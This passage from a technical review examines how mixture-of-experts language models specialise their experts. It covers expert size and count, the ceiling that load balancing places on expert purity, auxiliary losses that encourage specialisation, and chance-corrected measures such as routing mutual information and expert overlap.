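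Li and colleagues varied the number and size of experts separately, from 2 to 1,024 experts and from full size down to one sixty-fourth. They kept the number of active parameters fixed within each comparison. More total parameters always helped, whether they came from more experts or larger ones. For a given total, the best expert size depended mainly on the number of active parameters:

| Active parameters | Best expert size, as a fraction of an ordinary feed-forward network | Experts active per token at that size |
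|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1/4 to 1/2 | 2 to 4 |
| 110 million | 1/8 to 1/4 | 4 to 8 |
| 300 million | 1/8 or smaller | 8 or more |

For the two smaller models, the best size moved towards the larger end of its range as total parameters increased. The result for 300 million active parameters agrees with that of Dai and colleagues, whose model of about that size did best with eight active experts, the most they tried. But Li and colleagues disagree with Tian and colleagues (2025), who recommended much finer experts, and with Zhao and colleagues (2025), who recommended about seven active experts at every scale. Li and colleagues say the first disagreement arose because Tian and colleagues did not vary expert size and count separately.

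Splitting a network into parts doesn't improve its predictions by itself. When Li and colleagues split an ordinary feed-forward network into up to eight parts that all ran on every token, predictions got worse. An equally weighted sum of the parts can compute whatever the whole network could, up to a constant factor, so the decline probably came from how the parts trained rather than from lost capacity.

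The number of experts can also change how strongly a balancing method acts. Li and colleagues found that a balancing bias with the usual step of 0.001 impaired performance in layers with 512 or more experts, and they suspect that the step was too coarse. With a softmax gate, the average gate score among 512 experts is 0.002, so one step is about half the average score. Among 64 experts, one step is about a sixteenth of the average. Two models with the same bias step but different numbers of experts may therefore not have been balanced equally strongly.

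None of these three comparisons of expert size examined which tokens the router grouped together, so they don't show whether the smaller experts specialised more narrowly.

### Disabling the top experts

Dai and colleagues came closest to measuring how specialised small experts are when they blocked each token's highest-scoring experts. The loss rose faster with small experts than with large ones. The large-expert model followed the GShard design and used 2 of 16 experts, each six times as large as a small one. They blocked the same fraction of experts in both models. Blocking one sixteenth, for instance, removes the top choice of a token's two in the GShard model and about four of its seven choices in the small-expert model.

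The GShard model needed 50% more expert parameters to match the finer model's initial loss, so it plausibly had more to spare, whatever its experts specialised in. Only the finer model had a shared expert, which could have shifted the result either way, by reducing the damage or by making the routed experts harder to replace.

Two tests support the view that small experts use parameters efficiently. With four routed experts active instead of the usual seven, the finished DeepSeekMoE model predicted text about as well as a GShard model with the same total parameters. A new model trained with three active routed experts and one shared expert outperformed that GShard model with half as many active expert parameters. Both results concern what the experts can compute together, so they don't show why a small expert might be hard to replace. It may handle a narrow subject, or it may supply one part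 of a computation that all subjects need.

### A ceiling on purity

As the earlier example of an expert for Thai text showed, an even load limits how much of an expert's traffic can come from one domain. The general limit follows from arithmetic, not from an experiment. Assume that the load is exactly even over a training corpus of T tokens, that each token uses K different experts out of N, and that a domain contains a share q of the tokens. Each expert then processes KT/N tokens. At most qT of these can come from the domain, because a token can't use the same expert twice. The expert's purity, meaning the share of its traffic that comes from the domain, therefore satisfies

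$$\text{purity} \le \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{qT}{KT/N}\right) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{qN}{K}\right)$$

Activating a smaller fraction of experts can raise the maximum share of an expert's tokens that come from one domain, but splitting experts without changing that fraction does not. Suppose 10% of the corpus is code. With 8 of 64 experts active, each expert processes 12.5% of all tokens, so even one that receives every code token can be at most 80% code. With 8 of 256 active, each expert processes only 3.1% of all tokens and could receive only code. If each of the original 64 experts is instead split into four, with 32 of the resulting 256 active, the maximum is still 80% because each expert still processes 12.5% of all tokens.

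The table applies the formula to the values of N and K in released models:

| Model | N/K | Ceiling for a 1% domain | Ceiling for a 2.5% domain | Ceiling for a 10% domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 4 | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 | 8% | 20% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16 | 16% | 40% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32 | 32% | 80% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 56 | 56% | 100% | 100% |

In OLMoE's published data mixture, the code collection contributes 101 billion of 4,060 billion tokens, or 2.5%, so an expert with an equal share of the load could get at most 20% of its training tokens from that collection. For scientific papers from arXiv, which make up 0.5% of the mixture, the limit is about 4%. The limits for code and scientific text in general are somewhat higher, since other parts of the mixture also contain them.

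Real training meets the assumptions only approximately. If an expert carries half an equal share of the load, its ceiling doubles. A narrow balancing window lowers the ceiling. If every sequence came from one domain and the load were exactly even within each sequence, every expert would process the same fraction of every domain, and its purity would be q. Purity and global balance didn't conflict in the eight-language experiments of Falke and colleagues because qN/K is exactly 1 there.

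The mixture of text used for measurement also affects how specialised an expert appears. If an OLMoE expert received every token of the code collection and enough other text to reach an equal load, code would make up 20% of its traffic during training. If researchers then tested the model on equal amounts of code and other text, and the expert again received all the code and the same fraction of the rest, about 10%, code would make up 91% of its traffic. The expert would look like a code specialist on the test, even though most of its training traffic was other text.

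The same formula applies to any property of a token. If commas made up 4% of a corpus, they could make up at most 32% of the tokens sent to a balanced expert in a layer with 8 of 64 experts active. So when a large fraction of a layer's experts is active, an expert that receives a mix of token types is weak evidence that the model fails to distinguish those types.

### How many experts a domain gets

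We can also use the same assumptions to calculate how many experts serve each domain. A domain that makes up a share q of the data fills qKT routing slots, and each expert has KT/N slots, so the domain fills the equivalent of qN experts. If we also assume that every expert serves a single domain, qN is the number of experts that serve that domain.

In OLMoE, general web pages make up 95% of the training tokens. If all 64 experts carried equal load and each served only one domain, web pages would fill 61 of them and the code collection only 1.6. Since each code token needs eight different experts, the experts that serve code must also process other text. Even when experts serve several domains, equal load limits how many can get more than half their traffic from one domain. If the domain makes up a fraction q of the tokens and there are N experts, the number is less than 2qN. With 10% code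 and 64 experts, it is at most 12.

If a load-balanced model has four times as many experts for English as for Chinese, this is most likely because it trained on about four times as much English. The count doesn't show that English is harder or that the model represents it in more detail. Splitting every expert into four also multiplies the number of code experts by about four, without changing what the router distinguishes.

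Splitting can still make experts somewhat purer on average, because it shrinks the part of a topic that doesn't fill a whole expert. Suppose 20% of the corpus is code. In a layer with 1 of 8 experts active, code fills 1.6 experts. One expert can be pure, but it handles only 62.5% of the code, and the rest must share an expert with other text. With 8 of 64 active, code fills 12.8 experts, and 12 pure ones can take 94% of its routing slots. An expert can be completely pure in either layer, but the second leaves less code in mixed experts.

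Another argument for mixed experts, from Lasy and colleagues, is that text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so several must share each expert. This applies only to experts taken one at a time, since a topic without its own expert could still have its own combination of experts. The number of experts also doesn't determine which topics share one. Training therefore determined the pattern Lasy and colleagues found, in which experts combine mostly unrelated features, though somewhat more related ones than chance would produce.

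### Sparser routing and narrower experts

The ceiling implies that experts can become narrower as the active fraction falls. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for evidence that they do, in whole experts and in their neurons.

For the neurons, they tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, pieces of code and elements of LaTeX, a typesetting language. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They picked the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on 1 to 64 of them. If a single neuron is enough to recognise the concept, that neuron probably responds to little else. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the proportion of detections that are correct with the proportion of examples found and has a maximum of 1.

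With one neuron, the experts often scored almost as well as with many, while ordinary feed-forward networks did much worse. OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same developer with several times as many active parameters. Among the mixture-of-experts models, scores rose as the share of experts active fell from 25% in Mixtral to about 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the differences were small, with all scores between 0.90 and 1.00.

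To label whole experts, a language model read 20 passages in which an expert contributed most strongly to the hidden state and described that expert's role. The model was then used again to test whether the description distinguished passages where that expert was active from passages where others were. Most experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored above 0.8 on this test, and Qwen3, which has the sparsest routing, had the highest average. The descriptions were often narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or place names in Iran's administrative divisions. But they were based on the passages with the strongest response, so they may not describe most of the tokens routed to an expert.

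Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons and experts more specialised. Several features of their comparison could produce part of the trend:

- They reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept. Mixtral has 8 experts per layer to choose from and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few.
- They tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Unless they balanced examples and non-examples again after this step, an expert that received 90% examples would score 0.95 with a classifier that always answers yes. Sparser routing makes such one-sided traffic easier to achieve, so the score may reflect the router's sorting rather than the neurons.
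- They compared finished models. Mixtral, the only model with 25% active, may be upcycled and probably had a narrow balancing window, while Qwen3's developers balanced load over the global batch. OLMoE and the dense OLMo models also differ in training data and hyperparameters.

How often an expert runs should be compared with the fraction of experts that are active. Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. They found that these experts usually ran on their own prompts and, in 80% of cases, did not run on prompts written for other experts. With 8 of 64 experts active, a randomly chosen expert would not run on 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% figure is no evidence of selectivity. The finding that experts usually ran on their own prompts is much stronger evidence, since a randomly chosen expert would run on only 12.5% of tokens.

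Small artificial models allow cleaner comparisons because researchers know every feature in the data. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained such models with 100 features and 10 experts. Experts that represented more features without mixing them with others tended to run less often on arbitrary inputs but more often when those features were present. Herbst and colleagues cite toy-model experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) in which features overlapped less as routing became sparser. This supports a causal link in principle but gives little indication of how strong the link is in a language model that also has to balance its load.

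Domain structure can also exist below the level of whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that neurons specialised in a domain are concentrated in a few experts, although many of them serve several domains and there are no clear boundaries between domains at the level of experts. During pretraining, the importance of individual neurons shifted inside experts while measurements of whole experts stayed stable. A coarse layer may therefore have domain structure inside its experts that can't be seen in its routing log. Smaller experts might make some of that structure appear in the routing, but they would not necessarily create it.

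### Separating counting from learning

When a fine model's routing looks different from a coarse model's, the first step is to compare N/K in the two models. The arithmetic above accounts for some differences and leaves others to training:

| Difference in the finer or sparser model | What counting explains |
|---|---|
| More experts for each domain | An increase in proportion to N |
| More distinct combinations in the log | Much of it, since random routing would also produce more |
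| Purer experts at the same N/K | Only the reduction in rounding |
| Purer experts at a higher N/K | A higher ceiling, but not how close the experts come to it |
| More closely related topics within each expert | Little, if the measurement allows for chance |
| Lower prediction loss | Nothing, though the loss doesn't reveal what the experts group |

The part of the grouping that counting doesn't explain is learned, in the sense that training put it into the weights, but the balancing method may still have caused it.

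Purity is easier to compare between models as a fraction of its ceiling. Suppose two models have even load, code makes up 2.5% of their training data, and researchers measure purity on that same mixture. One model has 8 of 64 experts active, and its purest code expert gets 15% of its traffic from code, out of a possible 20%. The other has 8 of 256 active, and its purest code expert gets 40%, out of a possible 80%. The second expert looks far more specialised by raw purity, but it reaches only half of its ceiling, while the first reaches three quarters.

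## Losses that ask for specialisation directly

Some training recipes add a loss that encourages experts to differ from one another. If a model trained this way has well-separated experts, the separation is partly due to that loss, so the record of a model's recipe should include any such loss. Baidu introduced one with ERNIE 4.5, and Herbst and colleagues labelled the experts of a model from that family.

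These losses differ in what they push apart. For example, a loss can make the rows of the router's weight matrix point in different directions without changing which kinds of text go to which expert.

### Perpendicular router rows

The simplest design acts only on the router. Omi, Sen and Farhadi proposed it under the name SimBal in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*:

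$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimBal}} = \sum_{i} \big|\, \|e_i\|^2 - 1 \,\big| + \sum_{i \neq j} \big|\, e_i^{\top} e_j \,\big|$$

where e_i is the router's row for expert i. The first sum pulls the length of each row towards 1, and the second pulls every pair of rows towards a right angle. The formula contains no tokens and no loads, yet they meant it to replace the balancing loss. Their reasoning is that a router with perpendicular rows preserves the angles between hidden states, so similar tokens keep going to the same experts while the model trains. This is only partly true. In their larger model a hidden state has 1,536 numbers and the router has 32 rows, so the scores reflect 32 directions and ignore the rest.

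In models that use 4 of 32 experts, replacing a standard balancing loss with SimBal lowered perplexity from 14.086 to 13.685 at 627 million parameters and from 8.517 to 8.304 at 3.1 billion. Most of the improvement seems to come from dropping the balancing loss. In an appendix to the SimBal paper, the smaller model reached 13.708 with a balancing bias alone, 94% of the gain, and adding SimBal to the bias lowered perplexity by only another 0.013. The paper also introduces the standard loss as a sequence-level one, so a narrow balancing window may have put that loss at a disadvantage.

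To measure redundancy, Omi and colleagues sent the same tokens through every expert and averaged the cosine similarity of the outputs. In the larger model's least redundant layer, the similarity was 0.0241 with the balancing loss and 0.0028 with SimBal. SimBal doesn't train on expert outputs, so it doesn't minimise this similarity directly. But the typical angle between outputs only widens from 88.6 to 89.8 degrees.

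### Different outputs for the same token

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, added two losses to the standard balancing loss. Their orthogonality loss compares the outputs of the experts that process the same token. If o_i,t is expert i's output for token t, it adds up the projections of each output onto each of the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{o} = \sum_{t} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_t} \sum_{\substack{j \in \mathcal{T}_t \\ j \neq i}} \frac{o_{i,t}^{\top} o_{j,t}}{\|o_{j,t}\|^2}\, o_{j,t}$$

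As printed, this is a sum of vectors. A loss has to be a single number, so their code presumably uses the lengths of the projections. The variance loss rewards gate scores that change from token to token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{v} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( s_{i,t} - \bar s_i \big)^2$$

Here s_i,t is the rescaled gate score, which is zero for experts that the token doesn't use, and s̄_i is its average over the batch.

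The orthogonality loss doesn't require experts to process distinct types of tokens, though Guo and colleagues say it encourages this. Two experts that run together on every token have no orthogonality loss if their outputs are perpendicular. The variance loss doesn't require meaningful groups of tokens either. With 64 experts and six active, a router that picks experts at random and weights them equally has an average variance of 0.0024. If it still picks at random but gives nearly all the weight to one of the six, the variance rises to 0.015.

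They fine-tuned three finished models on mathematics, general language tasks and instructions. The table compares the balancing loss alone with all three losses together on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks):

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 29.3 → 33.4 | 15.7 → 35.0 | 51.5 → 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 33.2 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 50.9 | 40.2 → 43.6 |
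| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 35.8 → 40.4 | 82.3 → 87.6 | 63.6 → 70.6 |

Across 11 tests and three models, the method had the best score in 29 of 33 comparisons with four other training methods. It also reduced the paper's measure of expert overlap by up to 45% and raised the variance of routing scores by more than 150%. The load stayed about as even as with the balancing loss alone.

Some of the scores are odd. With the balancing loss, Moonlight solved 82% of GSM8K problems but answered only 36% of MMLU questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. The fine-tuning or the test set-up may have lowered the models' scores, and the methods may differ partly because some were less affected. Models fine-tuned without any auxiliary loss also did better than those with the balancing loss alone, so part of the new losses' benefit may come from undoing damage from the balancing loss.

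### Experts that respond to their own router row

Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, want each router row to represent what its expert is good at. Their loss takes three steps:

1. Treat the router's row for expert i as a stand-in for the tokens that go to that expert, and multiply each of its numbers by a random factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The largest allowed ε is half the distance to the nearest other row, divided by the row's own length.
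2. Feed each of these proxy tokens into the first weight matrix of every expert, and record the length of the result. Call it M_ij for proxy i and expert j.
3. Penalise every case in which a mismatched pair responds too strongly compared with a matched one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ERC}} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \Big[ \max(M_{ij} - \alpha M_{ii},\, 0) + \max(M_{ji} - \alpha M_{ii},\, 0) \Big]$$

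The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the loss is (it has nothing to do with the strength of a balancing loss). Suppose a layer has two experts with these responses:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Proxy 2 | 5 | 6 |

With α = 1, the only violation is that expert 1 responds more strongly to proxy 2 than to its own proxy, and the loss is 0.25. With α = 0.5, every mismatched response must be less than half as strong as the matched ones, and the loss is 1.5.

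The loss trains the experts to respond differently to router rows. It isn't computed on real text, so it doesn't reward specialising in any particular subject. It adds less than 1% to training time.

Lv and colleagues trained models from scratch using a design based on OLMoE. In a 15-billion-parameter model that used 8 of 256 experts, the loss raised scores on all eight reported tests by 0.4 to 2.2 points, with MMLU rising from 63.2 to 64.6. In a smaller model with 64 experts, most of the benefit depended on the random factors. Without them, the coupling fitted the router rows but not the tokens those rows represent.

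Lv and colleagues also tried ERNIE 4.5's loss, which, like SimBal, pushes router rows towards right angles, but it gave only limited gains. The rows in their ordinary model were already nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.15, whereas Ahrac and colleagues found averages of about 0.6 in a model with a balancing loss and a z-loss. How much such a loss can change the rows therefore depends on the rest of the training setup. Lv and colleagues conclude that weak coupling between routers and experts matters more than imperfect angles. Their description of ordinary routers and experts as uncoupled seems too strong, though, since Ahrac and colleagues found coupling in OLMoE, which had no loss designed to produce it.

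### Different experts for labelled domains

Only one of these designs asks for domain experts by name. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, label every training sequence with a domain. For each domain in a batch, they average the gate scores over all its tokens, which gives a distribution p_d over the experts. They then compare each pair of domains by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or 0.69, for distributions with no overlap:

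$$D_{JS}(p_a, p_b) = \tfrac12 \sum_i p_{a,i} \ln \frac{p_{a,i}}{m_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i p_{b,i} \ln \frac{p_{b,i}}{m_i}, \qquad m = \tfrac12 (p_a + p_b)$$

The loss is the average of −ln D_JS over all pairs of domains, so it pushes hardest on the pairs with the most similar routing. In the earlier example of a two-expert layer, code tokens had gate scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and prose tokens had 0.1 and 0.9, which gives a divergence of 0.37 and a loss of 1.0. If code and prose had the same average scores, the divergence would be zero and the loss would be about 18, the maximum set by a small constant in the formula.

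Li, Chen and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. They used either these three sources as labels or 49 labels, with 24 topics in each language plus mathematics. The table gives average scores on seven tests:

| Total parameters | No divergence loss | 3 labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8B | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
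| 15B | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

About half of the 15B model's gain with 49 labels came from one test, ARC-Challenge, where its score rose from 29.8 to 33.6. The paper calls the gain statistically significant because it exceeds three standard deviations, but these measure variation among four late checkpoints of the same run, not between separate runs. The advantage did persist after another 50 billion tokens of training.

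In a control experiment on the 8B model, Li, Chen and colleagues gave every document its own label. The average score was 34.88, compared with 35.12 without the loss. The gap is small, since scores varied by about 0.16 between checkpoints, but the extra separation didn't help. They conclude that the labels have to group similar texts, because otherwise the loss pushes documents that should share experts towards different ones.

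### Whether more specialisation makes a better model

Guo and colleagues present specialisation as a route to better performance, but Lv and colleagues found that it helps only up to a point. Their model with 64 experts performed best at α = 1, the mildest of the four settings they compared, and got worse when they made the loss stricter. Their model with 256 experts performed best at a stricter setting, α = 0.5. They think a layer needs to be able to find a good combination of eight experts for any input, which is easier with narrow specialists when there are many experts to choose from. The larger model was also twice as deep, so depth may explain some of the difference.

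They warn against treating the fine-tuning results from Guo and colleagues, and from others, as evidence that more specialisation is always better. One objection is that perpendicular outputs can be any size, so orthogonality doesn't show that an expert responds weakly to other experts' tokens. Another is that vectors with many dimensions are easily perpendicular. SimBal's figures support this second objection, since expert outputs were within two degrees of a right angle even under the balancing loss.

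The two sets of results are compatible. Every setting Lv and colleagues tried in the smaller model still did better than training without their loss, so they also found that some added specialisation helps. Guo and colleagues compared models with and without their losses, which can show a gain but not the point at which more specialisation would start to hurt performance.

The training stage differs too. Guo and colleagues adapted finished models to a limited set of tasks, many of them similar to the tests. Experts formed during pretraining may gain from sharper roles on such tasks, whereas a model trained from scratch has to learn everything that different texts have in common. Scale may also matter, because Lv and colleagues trained each of their smaller models on 500 billion tokens, while Guo and colleagues worked with two GPUs. The two teams measured different things, so a high level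 of specialisation in one paper could be a low level in the other.

I find the evidence for a limit more convincing than the evidence for any particular best level. 

The results of Falke and colleagues also suggest a limit to how strictly experts should be separated, since their models did worst when every token had to go to its own language's experts. The control with one label per document indicates that the choice of groups matters too, as well as how strictly they are separated.

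### When the measure resembles the loss

A model's score on a measure close to its training loss mainly shows that the training worked. With two domains of equal size, the divergence that Li, Chen and colleagues train on equals the mutual information between the domain and an expert drawn according to the gate scores. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) uses the average divergence between domains to measure specialisation, and reports that specialisation can coexist with an even load. A high divergence is more informative in an ordinary model than in one trained to increase it.

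The same problem affects the other designs to different degrees:

| Loss | What it pushes apart | Measure close to the loss | Evidence further from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBal | router rows | angles between router rows | similarity of expert outputs, perplexity |
| Orthogonality and variance | outputs for the same token; gate scores across tokens | expert overlap, variance of routing scores | test scores |
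| Router–expert coupling | experts' responses to router rows | largest allowed ε | test scores |
| Expert divergence | average gate scores of labelled domains | expert use by domain | damage from shuffling the router |

Lv and colleagues propose the largest allowed ε as a measure of specialisation. For router rows of equal length, it is 0.71 when the nearest two rows are perpendicular and 0.5 when the cosine between them is 0.5, so it describes the router's geometry, not which tokens go to which experts. They say it is uninformative in models trained without their loss, so it can't show how much specialisation the loss added. Falke and colleagues complain more broadly that the measures used by Guo, Lv, Omi and their colleagues are hard to interpret.

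The shuffling test is more useful because the models are not trained on it directly. Li, Chen and colleagues randomly reordered the router's rows in one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. In most layers, this raised perplexity more in the models trained with the divergence loss. The largest increase by far was in layer 4 of the model with 49 labels. The experts there were less interchangeable, so the loss had changed what they compute as well as which tokens they receive.

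None of this shows that the same groups would have formed without the loss. The added separation counts as a training artefact under the working test, because it appeared when Li, Chen and colleagues added the loss and kept the data and design fixed. Lasy and colleagues found a very different pattern in the models they studied, where routing across subsets of the Pile stayed close to each subset's share of the corpus.

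Routing in such a model can still reveal something about the data where it differs from the specialisation the loss rewards. If two labelled domains keep sharing experts despite the penalty, treating them alike probably helps next-token prediction. Groups that don't correspond to the labels are informative too. In the model trained with three labels, for instance, the specialisation loss did not directly reward separating English legal texts from English recipes, so a clear split between them would need another explanation.

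## Measuring specialisation against chance

To compare how much experts specialise under two recipes, researchers need a measure with a known value for a router with no preferences. Falke and colleagues point out that the field has no widely accepted measure of specialisation. Routing mutual information is a good candidate because it is zero when expert choice is independent of domain, but it still needs baselines, since several things besides a learned domain preference can raise it.

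### Routing mutual information

The measure is built on entropy, which is −Σ p ln p over the possible outcomes. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and ln N when N outcomes are equally likely. Hou and Yurtsever calculate the routing mutual information of a layer as

$$I = H(\text{expert}) - \sum_{d} p(d)\, H(\text{expert} \mid d)$$

where the first term is the entropy of the load over all the text, H(expert | d) is the entropy of the load within domain d, and p(d) is the domain's share of the text. The result is the average drop in uncertainty about the expert once we know the domain. It also equals the drop in uncertainty about the domain once we know the expert.

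Take a layer with two experts, of which each token uses one, and 100 tokens each of code and prose:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 20 |
| Prose | 20 | 80 |

Each expert receives half of all the tokens, so the first entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. Within either domain the split is 80 to 20, so the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.500. The mutual information is the difference, 0.193 nats, which is 28% of the 0.693 maximum.

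The maximum mutual information is the lower of two limits, one set by the domains and one by the layer. The first is the entropy of the domains, which is ln 7, or 1.95, for seven equal domains. The second is ln(N/K) for a layer that sends each token to K of its N experts. Each token uses K different experts, so no expert can fill more than 1/K of a domain's slots, and the entropy within a domain is at least ln K. Mutual information is the entropy of the total load, which is at most ln N, minus the average entropy within domains. With seven equal domains, Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts per token, therefore can't score above ln 4, or 1.39. OLMoE's layer limit is higher, at ln 8, or 2.08, so its maximum is 1.95.

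### Why an even load is not evidence

MaxVio and the entropy of the load describe how much work each expert gets, whatever the work consists of. The table compares five possible routers for the same layer:

| Code, experts 1 / 2 | Prose, experts 1 / 2 | MaxVio | Load entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
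| 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 0.8 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 100 / 0 | 60 / 40 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.164 |

The first three have perfectly even load but range from no specialisation to complete specialisation. The last two have uneven load, and only one of them specialises. Load entropy limits how much a router can specialise, because if a router always picks the same experts, its choices can't depend on the domain. Below that limit, load entropy doesn't indicate how much the router specialises.

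Trained models behave the same way. On the mixed corpus, Hou and Yurtsever's own bias method lowered MaxVio from 0.83 in the released OLMoE to 0.07, but mutual information barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.145. In all the models they probed, load entropy stayed within 3% of its maximum, although some had twice the mutual information of others.

Load can also be quite concentrated when its entropy is close to the maximum. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, recorded the routing of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses 8 of 256 experts, on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 of code. Load entropy was 89% of its maximum on Wikipedia and 92% on code. They describe the load as well balanced, though a layer that spread its tokens evenly over 138 experts and ignored the other 118 would also score 89%. The two kinds of text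 also favoured different experts. The divergence between their loads, which equals mutual information for two domains of equal size, averaged 0.258 nats, or 37% of the maximum. It rose from 0.135 in the first layer to 0.338 in the last.

### The floor from shuffled labels

A finite sample never gives exactly zero, even if the router ignores the domain. Hou and Yurtsever got their floor of 0.0007 nats by keeping every routing decision and randomly reassigning the domain labels among their 1,792 test texts. The released OLMoE's 0.141 nats is about 200 times that floor, so its routing certainly depends on the domain. But 0.141 is only 7% of ln 7, so a single routing slot gives little information about which domain a token came from.

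They shuffled the labels of whole texts, which matters because tokens in one text tend to use similar experts. If all routing slots were independent, the mutual information expected by chance would be roughly

$$\frac{(N-1)(D-1)}{2n}$$

for N experts, D domains and n slots. Their texts fill 58.7 million slots in each layer, which gives 0.000003 nats, about 200 times less than the floor they measured. Anyone who shuffled the labels of single tokens would use a floor near this lower value and could mistake accidental differences between texts for specialisation.

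Chen and Yao resampled single routing choices and got a noise floor of 0.000032 nats, so they describe their result of 0.258 nats as nearly four orders of magnitude above noise. That margin is probably too large, but even if the true floor were 200 times higher, at 0.0064 nats, their result would still be 40 times the floor.

The right unit to shuffle depends on the property being tested. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) studies linguistic categories and shuffles by sentence. It also calculates mutual information from gate scores instead of the selected experts, so an expert that narrowly misses selection still counts. For a model with a balancing bias, this measures the router's scores before the bias is applied rather than which experts ran.

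Some papers rescale mutual information, which can make the score depend on load again. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a separate encoder to group tokens by meaning, then divides the mutual information between group and expert by the average of their two entropies. This formula gives the first and last routers in the table above scores of 0.28 and 0.27, although the first has 18% more mutual information with the domain. The last router has a smaller divisor because its load is uneven. Dividing by the entropy of the domains alone avoids this problem, since that entropy is the same for every recipe tested on the same text. The paper also subtracts a baseline, computed by randomly permuting the assignments while keeping each expert's load, which corrects for finite samples but not for the effect of load on the divisor.

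### Overlap between sets of experts

Another common measure counts how many experts two tokens or two domains have in common. If a router picks K of N experts at random, the expected fraction of one set that also appears in the other is K/N. This is 25% for Mixtral (2 of 8 experts), 12.5% for a model that uses 8 of 64, and 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3 (8 of 256). An overlap of 25% is therefore what chance predicts in Mixtral, but eight times what it predicts in DeepSeek-V3.

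One remedy is to subtract the chance level and divide by the largest possible excess:

$$\frac{\text{overlap} - K/N}{1 - K/N}$$

The chance-corrected overlap is 0 at chance and 1 for identical sets of experts. A raw overlap of 40% becomes 0.20 when the router picks 2 of 8 experts and 0.38 when it picks 8 of 256.

For longer lists, the size of the list replaces K. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that different models' answers to the same question share about 60% of their experts. For each answer, they took the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing, then divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in either. If each set contains a share s of all experts, chance alone gives about s/(2 − s), which is 33% when each set contains half the experts and 60% when each contains three quarters. The paper reports no chance level, so the 60% might reflect real similarity or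 none. The comparison with answers to different questions still holds, and repeated answers by one model to one question overlapped much more than different models' answers to either the same question or different ones.

Overlap can also fall below chance. Chen and Yao listed the 64 busiest of 256 experts for Wikipedia text and for code. The two lists shared 16.4% of their members, compared with 25% for random lists, and Chen and Yao conclude that routing actively separates the two domains. Load balancing could cause some of the low overlap. If a corpus were half code and half prose and the load were exactly even, every expert with an above-average load on code would have a below-average load on prose, so two lists of above-average experts would share no members. Balancing constrains any two domains much less when the corpus has many, but it still puts the expected overlap slightly below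 that of random lists.

The overlap between random sets is sometimes too low a baseline. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* selects the 6.25% of neurons in a layer that contribute most to the output for a domain, taking the router's weights into account. Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons and samples from different domains shared 15–24%, while random sets would share 6.25%. But the important neurons cluster in certain experts, so two samples would share more than 6.25% just by using the same experts. The paper therefore also calculates the overlap expected if the number of neurons selected from each expert stayed the same but the neurons within each expert were chosen at random. The same-domain overlap exceeded this stricter baseline by 22 to 40 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

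### Three baselines for a domain pattern

Shuffled labels rule out accidents of sampling, but not other explanations for a domain pattern. Two further baselines replace the router and repeat the same measurement:

| Baseline | Procedure | What a higher score from the real router suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign domain labels among whole texts | Its choices depend on the domain, or on something that varies with it |
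| Token hash | Give each token type K fixed, randomly chosen experts | It follows the domain more closely than an arbitrary sorting of the vocabulary would |
| Untrained linear router | Give the router random weights and the same hidden states | Training made it more sensitive to the domain than a random map is |

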